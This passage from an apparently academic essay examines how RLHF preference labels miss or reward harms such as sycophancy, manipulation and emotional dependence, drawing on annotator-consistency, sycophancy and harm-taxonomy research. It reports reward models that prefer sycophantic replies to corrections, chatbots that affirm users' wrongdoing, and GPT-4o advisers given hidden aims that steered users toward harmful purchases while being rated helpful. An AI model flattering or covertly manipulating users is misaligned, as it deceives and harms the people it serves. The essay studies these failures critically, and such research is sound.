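Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at people who had rated the same thing more than once and concluded that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences. They drew on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on subjects they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

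One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

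The researchers' most important result for harms is that the annotators they classed as more consistent rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent ones did. Filtering out the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. If the consistent annotators are right, counting all annotators equally understates harm.

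It is not clear that they are right. The measure behind this result compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. A theme can contain both innocent and dangerous questions, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them will give widely varying ratings and may count as inconsistent. In simulated panels of five, verdicts also flipped for 17 requests when the researchers drew only consistent annotators, and for 11 when they drew only inconsistent ones. Some verdicts are so close that almost any change of panel will flip them.

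These were also scores from 0 to 100 rather than pairwise choices. Someone who doesn't know whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still know which of two greetings they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that preferences people construct on the spot still carry some signal. Unease about an unnamed harm is probably one of these constructed preferences. The rater has a real reaction but no settled view, so they might respond differently next week.

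The researchers recommend showing raters some items twice and giving less weight to those who contradict themselves. This could backfire when a reaction is faint. Suppose unease leads every rater to pick the harmless response 55% of the time instead of 50%. The chance that a rater picks the same response both times is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, compared with 50% for a rater who chooses at random. The check would therefore treat uneasy raters as if they had no preference. If the same 55% came from one rater in ten who always rejects the harm while the others choose at random, the check would easily identify that rater.

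Repeating items doesn't reveal why someone is consistent, either. A rater who always picks the longer response would pass.

### How many comparisons a faint reaction needs

A reaction too faint to detect in any one rater can still show up when a developer pools many choices. Take the same example, in which unease moves choices from 50% to 55%, and suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. The usual formula for the number of comparisons is:

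n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The number rises steeply as the reaction weakens, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the comparisons needed.

| Choices against the harm | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Only pairs in which exactly one response contains the harm count towards these totals. If the harm appears in 90% of the model's responses, and the developer samples the two responses in each pair independently, 18% of pairs count, so the developer needs about 4,300 pairs to get 780 that do. If the harm appears in 99% of responses, the developer needs about 39,000 pairs.

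A large developer can collect this many pairs. HH-RLHF alone has 160,800 training pairs. The harder problem is knowing which pairs to count, because sorting pairs by whether they contain a harm requires a concept of that harm. The reward model can learn the pattern from unsorted pairs, but then nobody has tested whether it did.

Careless labels weaken the pattern further. If raters hit the wrong button 10% of the time, 55% becomes 54% and the number of comparisons needed rises from 780 to about 1,220. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the result. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses for the model with 86 million parameters. For the model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved when 32.6% were reversed.

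Accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is the measure developers usually watch, and it barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. If one response scores one point higher than another, raters choose it 73% of the time. Reversing 23.5% of the labels at random lowers that to 62%, the rate expected from a half-point lead. The better response is still ahead, as it would be at any reversal rate below 50%, so a reward model that fits these labels perfectly ranks the pair correctly and loses no accuracy.

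Random errors weaken all preferences together, so they would not by themselves cause another preference to mask raters' unease. But in practice, errors may fall mostly on close calls, where raters have the least to go on. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed its ranking on only 23%. Faint unease that splits raters 55 to 45 makes a pair a close call, where errors do the most damage.

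Wu also found that the smaller model relied more on length as more labels were reversed. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

A preference for length can outweigh faint unease about a harm, even when raters make no errors. In the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters choose against a harmful response 55% of the time, the harm lowers its score by 0.2 points. Suppose raters also pick the longer response 60% of the time when the two are otherwise equal, which means length adds 0.4 points. If the harmful response is the longer one, it comes out 0.2 points ahead, and raters choose it 55% of the time. Their unease still affects their choices, but anyone who only counts the labels will conclude that they slightly prefer the harm.

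The developer can correct for this by estimating the effects of length and harm together, if the harmful response is sometimes the shorter one. The more strongly the differences in length and in harm are correlated, the more comparisons this takes. With a correlation of 0.9, the developer would need about 4,100 comparisons instead of 780. If the harmful response is longer by the same amount in every pair, no number of comparisons will separate the two effects, and the developer has to write new pairs in which the responses are equally long.

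## Harms that raters experience as benefits

Some harms please the rater. Flattery feels like support, and people who fall for a manipulative argument usually believe they made up their own minds. The rater does react to these harms, so they are not unperceived in the sense used so far. But because the rater likes them, the label favors the response that contains them and so rewards the harm.

In the lonely-user example, raters pick response A 27% of the time if they see the dependence-building and 73% if they miss it. Another rater might take "I understand you better than most people will" as extra care. If that rater adds a point for dependence-building instead of subtracting two, A scores 3 against B's 1 and wins 88% of the time. For an even split, raters who see the harm must make up half the pool if everyone else misses it, but 62% if everyone else enjoys it.

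Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because pooling thousands of choices brings out a faint pleasure as readily as a faint unease.

### Agreement in early preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided early evidence that raters reward flattery. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests support. The researchers took 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They estimated how much each feature raised a response's chance of being chosen. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

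Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. In HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers who rated the responses were also the users, so a response that matched the user's beliefs matched the rater's own.

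The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that gap probably reflects higher scores for detail, because the bare corrections explained nothing, while each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

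Crowdworkers who compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. The replies did not flatter them, so when they chose a false one, it was because it had persuaded them. They did not perceive the harm, as with the invented buyers in the reply about the course. Flattery can directly influence raters only when they judge replies to their own messages, as ordinary users do when they rate a chat.

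### Approval in personal conflicts

Later work moved from questions of fact to questions of conduct, where nobody can look up the right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they wrote.

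They first compared 11 models with people. For each model, they measured the share of replies explicitly taking a side that affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models affirmed the user 48% more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The researchers chart this as a difference from the human rate, so they probably mean 48 percentage points (about 87% against 39%), although news reports have treated it as a relative increase.

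The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had said yes, so the human rate of siding with the user was 0% by construction. The models sided with the user in 51% of cases. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature. When the models took a side, they affirmed the statement 47% of the time.

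These rates leave out most of the models' replies to the first and third sets, because many took no explicit side. Typically, about 885 of a model's 3,027 replies to the advice questions counted. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers also calculated explicit affirmation as a share of all replies. By that measure, two of the 11 models affirmed users less often than people did on the advice questions, while the others still affirmed them more. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to the preprint, so the rates do not describe current models.

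Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their actions or told them they were wrong. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like in the first experiment, and whether they attributed it to an AI or a person in the second, though an AI had written all the replies. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as ordinary commercial models did.

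| Effect of an approving reply, in points | Written reply, style varied (804 people) | Written reply, source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
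| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave most of these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, acting to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

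Each participant rated one adviser, so the experiments produced no pairwise comparisons, but they allow a rough estimate of how often raters would prefer an approving reply. The uncertainty around the live-chat result implies that quality ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points from person to person. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant from the approving group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. If raters comparing the two replies side by side preferred the approving one at that rate, a developer would need only about 240 comparisons to detect the preference, and a reward model trained on those choices would give approving replies almost 0.4 points more reward.

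However, Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies only with disapproving ones. Participants may have liked the approving reply partly because the alternative scolded them, and a tactful reply that raised the other person's side might have done as well as flattery. Cheng and colleagues list the missing neutral condition as a limitation, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral AI, designed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of its studies also include an AI that challenges the user. The paper mainly examines effects on people's other relationships, and its title states the main finding.

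### Whether participants saw through the flattery

Comments that participants wrote after the live chat suggest that most did not recognize the model's approval as flattery. Some called the approving model "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint's analysis of these comments, 7% of participants who had talked to the approving model mentioned its objectivity, compared with 8% for the disapproving model, a difference that could easily be chance. The *Science* paper describes such remarks as frequent, which overstates 7%. But nobody had asked about objectivity, so participants who took it for granted would have had no reason to mention it.

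In the second experiment, approving replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, raising their belief that they were in the right by a further 0.72 points and lowering their willingness to repair the conflict by a further 0.52 points. People who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated its quality lower than when they thought a person had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much.

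*Science* published a commentary alongside the study, *In defense of social friction* (2026), by the psychologist Anat Perry. She told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that the subtle flattery people meet as they use chatbots more "makes us feel good". In a letter the journal printed in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preferences. According to extracts in a blog post, Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng also objected that the study's human baseline of highly rated comments and expert advice may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too.

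In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is right, because users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had used strangers with no stake in the conflict as the baseline because many people expect an AI to judge as a neutral outsider would, and paid crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results. They leave open whether close friends would have flattered the user more or less than strangers did. The answer would not change the experiments' finding that approval raised ratings.

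### Manipulation that people call helpful

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested influence with a hidden aim, which is harder to see than flattery. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI for at least ten turns and rated them again.

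All the AI advisers ran on GPT-4o. A neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. One manipulative adviser had a secret target among the harmful options and earned a notional 100 points for steering the user to it, but none if the user ended up with the good option. A second manipulative adviser had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
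|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

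The abstract gives a higher figure, 35.8%, for harmful switches with the neutral adviser on purchases. Using that figure would make the effect smaller but would not remove it. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, so the last row for each topic counts only people who volunteered a suspicion, and others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants found the manipulative advisers about as helpful as the neutral one. This holds for emotional problems when the adviser had only a hidden aim (86.4% against 87.1%). On purchases, the adviser that also had a list of tactics was rated noticeably less helpful than the neutral one, so ratings would have counted somewhat against it. These gaps are uncertain because each group had only about 40 people. The pattern is still worrying for training, because the tactics made manipulation easier to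 notice but no more effective, so raters would penalise the clumsier manipulator more than the subtler one.

Much of this manipulation was pleasant. When the adviser with tactics discussed emotional problems, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its messages, which a rater would see as encouragement, and used guilt in only 5.1%.

A chatbot can also influence people without saying anything false or flattering. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were all even. An ordinary chatbot tended to give them examples that fitted their current guess, as did a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess. People who received random even numbers found the rule nearly five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. The harm came from which examples the chatbot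 selected, so a rater who checked each one would find nothing wrong.

Deceptive interface designs, often called dark patterns, steer users towards what benefits the service, for instance by hiding the button that declines a subscription. Researchers have studied whether knowing about this manipulation protects people. In 2020, Di Geronimo and colleagues showed 589 people popular mobile apps containing such designs. Most did not recognise them, though people did better once the researchers had told them about the issue. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) describes earlier interviews in which users could not name the harm and sensed only that something was "off".

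In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Doublet and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people and found that they generally knew manipulative designs could influence them, but that this knowledge did not equip them to resist. A companion paper, *All in one stroke?* (2021), reports that general awareness was unrelated to how likely people were to be influenced. People who could recognise more of the designs thought they were less at risk, but they may have been safer or only more confident.

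Voting against a manipulative reply is easier than resisting it as a customer, because a rater only has to notice the manipulation. Someone who would give in to "the ones who wait tend to regret it" when buying a course might still mark it down in someone else's chat. Users who rate their own conversations lack this advantage, because the manipulation has already shaped their judgement.

### The objection that a preferred response is not a harm

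If people like approving replies, trust them and want more of them, a critic can fairly ask on what grounds a researcher calls those replies harmful. Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and the usual objection is that adults know their own lives better than a developer does. Someone who asks for support after a quarrel and gets it has received what they asked for. If they were right, becoming more confident of it does not harm them, and some quarrels don't require an apology.

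The evidence partly supports the critic. Cheng and colleagues used the judgments of strangers on Reddit to determine who was in the wrong, and they acknowledge that their results probably reflect American norms. Meng adds in a letter that a less sycophantic assistant might also seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

But overriding a choice is paternalistic only when people are choosing for themselves. The person waiting for an apology didn't choose the reply that made it less likely, and counting their loss doesn't override anyone's judgement about their own good. Raters also choose for others, since their labels shape what the model will tell millions of people, so a developer who leaves the labels alone still imposes the raters' preferences on others.

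When a flattering reply harms the person who chose it, its critics need to show that the choice doesn't reflect what that person really wants. Later regret is the most direct evidence because it is the person's own judgment, as when Claude users wished they hadn't sent messages it had written for them. But people whom manipulation has fully convinced won't feel regret, and people who do feel it may be mistaken, for instance if they regret an honest message because it turned out badly.

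A related answer is based on informed preference. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that what matters is what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Someone who buys the course because they falsely believe other serious people have signed up wants a good course, not invented buyers. Similarly, participants who took approval as an objective verdict wanted an honest opinion, and telling them that the model would have approved of almost anything would respect that preference.

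A developer could test this by telling raters how the adviser was set up and asking them to choose again. Cheng and colleagues explained the manipulation to their live-chat participants, but only after collecting the ratings. If ratings of the approving model fell after such an explanation, the original ratings would have been based on a mistake, but if they stayed high, the critic's case would be much stronger.

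Some preferences persist under full information and still look suspect because of how they formed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that they adjust to what is available without the person intending it. He objected to how these preferences form, so his criticism does not apply to a person who deliberately learns to want less.

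Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described women in an Indian village who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger because they knew no other way to live. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water and electricity. Likewise, a user who has gone years without close friends might sincerely prefer an assistant that asks them to confide in it before anyone else. A rater who speaks African American Vernacular English, and whose teachers always marked it as wrong, might be grateful when a model "corrects" it and so experience cultural disrespect as help.

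This answer is also the easiest to abuse, because anyone can call a preference they dislike adaptive. Nussbaum relied on a list of things every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and forming attachments, which she hoped people with different values could accept. Elster's version requires knowing how the preference arose. A pairwise label includes neither such a standard nor the preference's history, so a developer who discounts a choice as adaptive has to justify that with something other than the label.

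The objection still holds when none of these answers applies. Suppose the lonely user knows that replies like response A build dependence, and has friends to call, but wants an hour of warmth tonight anyway. The reply doesn't deceive them or harm anyone else, and they may never regret choosing it. If they pick A, the label records what they want, and a developer who reverses it on the grounds that building dependence should count double is overruling the user.

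## Guidelines that fix the harm categories in advance

Developers settle some of these questions when they write the raters' instructions. Suppose a rater finds response A warmer than response B but feels uneasy about the phrase "come to me first" in A. If asked which reply they would rather receive, they may pick A. If asked which would be better for someone who is often alone, they may pick B. If given a list of crimes and insults and told to tick any that the reply contains, they will tick nothing. The rater's reactions are the same in all three cases, but the instructions determine which of them, if any, affects the label.

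In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues named two ways of writing such instructions. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, so their disagreements are part of the data. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one written standard, so a disagreement is a mistake or a sign that the standard is unclear. Separate groups of annotators labelled the same Twitter posts as hateful or not. Those who gave their own opinion agreed little, and those who got only a short definition of hate speech agreed no more, but those who got detailed guidelines agreed far more.

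Under descriptive instructions, pairwise feedback can register a harm that raters cannot name, because their unease counts even if they can't explain it. Under prescriptive instructions, it registers such a harm only if the standard covers it. Under either kind, it does not register a harm that raters don't perceive, unless the guidelines prompt them to look for it.

The examples in the instructions matter too. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding and found that crowdworkers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions, which left those patterns overrepresented in the data. These workers were writing test questions rather than judging replies, so the result only suggests how examples might affect raters. If every harmful reply in the guidelines is an insult or a recipe for a weapon, raters will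 probably look for harms of those kinds.

### What five sets of categories cover

Anthropic's early comparisons, which became HH-RLHF, are close to the descriptive end. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

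The researchers' instructions still steered workers in certain directions. To collect harmful replies, workers tried to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things and picked the worse of two responses, which is unlikely to produce a reply that quietly builds dependence. For helpfulness, the researchers repeatedly warned about invented facts and wrote that helping with a difficult personal situation "might involve showing empathy and understanding". A worker could follow that advice and choose response A. The researchers also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so very faint unease was not represented in the data.

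DeepMind was more prescriptive with Sparrow, a chat assistant that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for it. In one task, raters chose the best of several responses. In another, they tried to make the model break a particular rule and then judged whether it had.

One of Sparrow's rules is "Do not build a relationship to the user". The researchers based it on earlier work warning that people may over-rely on systems that seem human. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow written specifications, illustrates a rule of the same name with two replies to a student's thanks. The bad reply includes "You're my favorite person to talk to", and the good one just offers more help with homework. Response A clearly breaks this rule. Sparrow's list also forbids microaggressions,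 which it defines as subtle signs of bias against historically marginalised groups, but has no rule about manipulation.

Ji and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, asked crowdworkers to check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and animal abuse. A later dataset from the same line of work, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), has 19 categories, including "Mental Manipulation". AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is for testing finished models rather than labelling training data. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers twelve hazards, including violent crime, defamation, hate and unqualified specialist advice.

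| | Manipulation | Cultural disrespect | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Left to workers | Left to workers | Left to workers |
| Sparrow | Not listed | Stereotypes and microaggressions | Building a relationship with the user |
| BeaverTails | Not listed; the nearest is "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" | Discrimination, stereotypes and injustice | Not listed |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | "Mental Manipulation" | Insulting or discriminatory behaviour | Not listed; the nearest is "Psychological Harm" |
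| AILuminate 1.0 | Not listed | Hate only | Not listed |

A harm may not fit a category whose name seems to cover it. *PKU-SafeRLHF* grades psychological harm from "everyday anxiety" through long-term depression to widespread trauma after large-scale events. A user who grows dependent on an assistant and feels fine has none of these. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions increased attachment without any discernible effect on emotional health. Similarly, a model that "corrects" African American Vernacular English is not insulting anyone in the usual sense, and a rater who thinks Standard American English is the only correct kind would not call the correction discrimination.

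Some newer lists come closer. *SGM* (2025) describes a later version of BeaverTails for images and text that has a category called "Unethical Betrayal and Deceptive Behavior". *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives AI judges a set of rules that forbid sycophancy, "even when the user explicitly seeks agreement", and helping with targeted political manipulation. The rules also call for respectful use of dialects. But another rule calls for engaging content and "genuine interest in the user's goals", and a judge could cite that rule in favour of response A.

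These differences cause trouble when a developer combines datasets. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety checks to new policies, partly attributes label disagreements to mismatches between a dataset's categories and the hazards on MLCommons' and OpenAI's lists. A reply that PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators mark as mental manipulation could be harmless by AILuminate's list, even if no one made a mistake.

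### What a list adds

The best evidence for lists comes from an experiment on Sparrow's rules. Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. About half of the people had one specific rule to break. The rest had a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged all the conversations, with two raters for each rule.

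Raters agreed more when asked about specific harms than about harm in general. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.53 for the combined answers about specific harms and 0.37 for harm in general. The researchers also trained two classifiers on the same conversations to predict whether any rule had been broken. The classifier that received the text of each rule reached an AUC of 0.85, while the one that learned a single concept of harm reached 0.77. With half the data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69.

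Listing a harm in the guidelines can also make raters notice it. Some raters may first learn of a harm such as dependence-building from the guidelines. Reading about it is probably not enough, though. Participants given the general rule seldom tried to get financial advice out of the model, even though the rule against it was among their examples. Participants given that specific rule as their task found violations more often, which suggests that raters need to be asked about a harm directly.

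Lists also make developers easier to hold to account. An outsider can read Sparrow's rules and object that manipulation is missing, but would have to work out what the intuitions of Anthropic's crowdworkers were before making the same objection to them.

Listing a harm doesn't guarantee that training reduces it. Sparrow had a rule against microaggressions, but raters agreed little about them, and training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attempts to provoke them. The researchers had collected less data on that rule to protect raters' well-being. They also suspected that many people who compared responses had never done the rule task and so unknowingly picked rule-breaking responses.

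Some harms show up only across many replies, so a rule about individual statements cannot catch them. Glaese and colleagues give the example of an assistant that never says women make bad scientists but rarely mentions women when users ask about notable scientists. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but its bias score on one test of whether models rely on gender stereotypes rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means always following the stereotype.

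### A manipulative reply on a fixed checklist

Take the reply about the expensive course, with its invented buyers. An annotator working under the BeaverTails guidelines would handle it like this:

1. They check the reply against the 14 categories, most of which have nothing to do with a course. The category for misinformation looks promising because the buyers don't exist. But *Safe RLHF* (2023), which uses the same list, defines it as false or misleading information about ethical issues or safety, and enrolment figures are neither. The category for financial crime would fit a scam, but nothing on the screen shows one. "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" remains, and an annotator would tick it only if they had already recognised the reply as manipulative.
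2. If they tick nothing, the reply gets the label "safe". An annotator who noticed nothing and an annotator who felt uneasy but found no suitable category produce the same label.
3. Annotators then rank several replies to the user for harmlessness, with the labels in view. The guidelines require every "safe" reply to rank above every "unsafe" one. If another reply tells the user to keep their money but insults the people selling the course, an annotator may have marked it unsafe for offensive language. The manipulative reply then has to rank as the more harmless of the two.
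4. The researchers train a cost model, a kind of reward model in which high scores mean harm, on both the rankings and the labels.

In the third step, annotators who feel uneasy about the manipulative reply can rank it below another "safe" one. They can also flag a label they think is wrong, although Ji and colleagues expected this to be rare. The researchers asked annotators how certain they were, which helps with doubtful cases, but an annotator who missed the manipulation would feel quite certain.

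The label "safe" does more damage than a missing label would, because it pushes the cost model's score for a reply below zero. If C is that score, each "unsafe" label adds a penalty of −log sigmoid(C), and each "safe" label adds −log sigmoid(−C). The reward model's penalty has the same form but uses the difference between two replies' scores. Sparrow's raters could answer "unsure", and the researchers discarded those answers, so at least they did not count as approval.

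Suppose that a share q of annotators mark replies of this kind as unsafe. Considering the labels alone, the total penalty is smallest when:

sigmoid(C) = q, or C = log(q / (1 − q))

If one annotator in ten recognises the manipulation, C is about −2.2 and the checklist verdict is "safe". C rises above zero only when more than half of the annotators recognise it. In a pairwise comparison, the same one in ten could shift the result to 55% against the reply.

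The minority's judgement still affects the score. A harmless reply that one annotator in a hundred marks as unsafe by accident would score about −4.6, so the manipulative reply, at −2.2, has a higher cost. Whether the difference matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Ji and colleagues trained their policy to maximise helpfulness minus a weight times the cost, and the weight falls towards zero as long as the average cost stays below zero. Once the weight reaches zero, training no longer penalises the manipulative reply more than the harmless one.

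The developer's tests may not reveal the problem either. Ji and colleagues measured the safety of four models with 140 prompts, ten for each category. A model that manipulated every shopper could have scored perfectly, because no prompt tested for manipulation and no category covered it. A wrong "safe" label is harder to notice than a missing label because it looks like a valid result.

Guidelines with a fixed list of harms could add a box for any other harm. The general rule in DeepMind's Sparrow worked somewhat like this, and at least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted it contained harms that the specific rules did not cover. All 19 were about dangerous information or misinformation, which an existing academic taxonomy already described, so none of them involved a harm that lacked a name.

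### Whose judgement the labels express

Whether "safe" is the wrong label for an unlisted harm depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' judgement by choosing as the designers would have chosen. They may supply evidence about something other than the designers' opinions, such as a fact or a community's standards. Or they may hold authority, so that the designers should follow their decision because of who they are, much as people accept an elected body's decision even when they disagree with it.

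If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement to new cases, an unlisted harm counts only if the designers would object to it. The list contains the harms they have thought of so far, so a rater who is uneasy about a response should ask them. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The approach fails if the rater doesn't ask, or if the designers have the same hermeneutical gap and can't say what is wrong either.

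If raters are meant to supply evidence, the developer should want to know when they feel uneasy about a harm the guidelines don't list. If the checklist has no place to record that unease, the evidence is lost. Selecting raters who agree with the designers makes this worse, because it removes people who notice harms the designers miss.

But people can report reliably only on things they are in a position to know. Coyne treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a question about a community's beliefs, so the people to ask are members of that community or others who know its standards well. A rater with a search engine could check whether other buyers exist. The month-long trials suggest that hardly anyone can predict dependence from a single reply, so raters' evidence about it is weak however the developer words the question.

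If raters hold authority, they can declare something a harm and the designers have to accept it. Coyne argues that such authority requires a random or representative group of people, and a developer that has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Neither Anthropic's crowdworkers nor Sparrow's raters were such a group. When designers fix the list of harms in advance, they also keep raters from deciding what counts as harm, which is the decision that would matter most here.

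Coyne classes both Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and Sparrow as evidence, a label that fits the Anthropic comparisons well but Sparrow less well. Sparrow's raters practised on examples with the researchers' answers and explanations, and the researchers used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of a set of comprehension checks. Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' answers as a sign of extension. When a rater reports a microaggression that the researchers would not have seen, the report may teach them something if the rater is a witness, but it is an error if the rater's job is to reproduce the researchers' judgement.

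Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate qualities and choose the right role for each. For the lonely user, a developer might ask psychologists what response A is likely to do over time and ask a representative panel how much warmth is worth that risk. This would improve on a single question about which reply is better, but someone must still name dependence as one of the qualities, so it can't help with a harm that nobody involved has a concept for.

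### How emotional reliance became a category

OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance more than a year before it began testing every new model for it. The GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, has a section on the subject, which describes testers whose language might suggest a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." In March 2025, Phang and colleagues published their study of emotional use of ChatGPT. In May, after withdrawing the flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that it was researching emotional reliance but had not made it part of the process for deciding whether to release a model.

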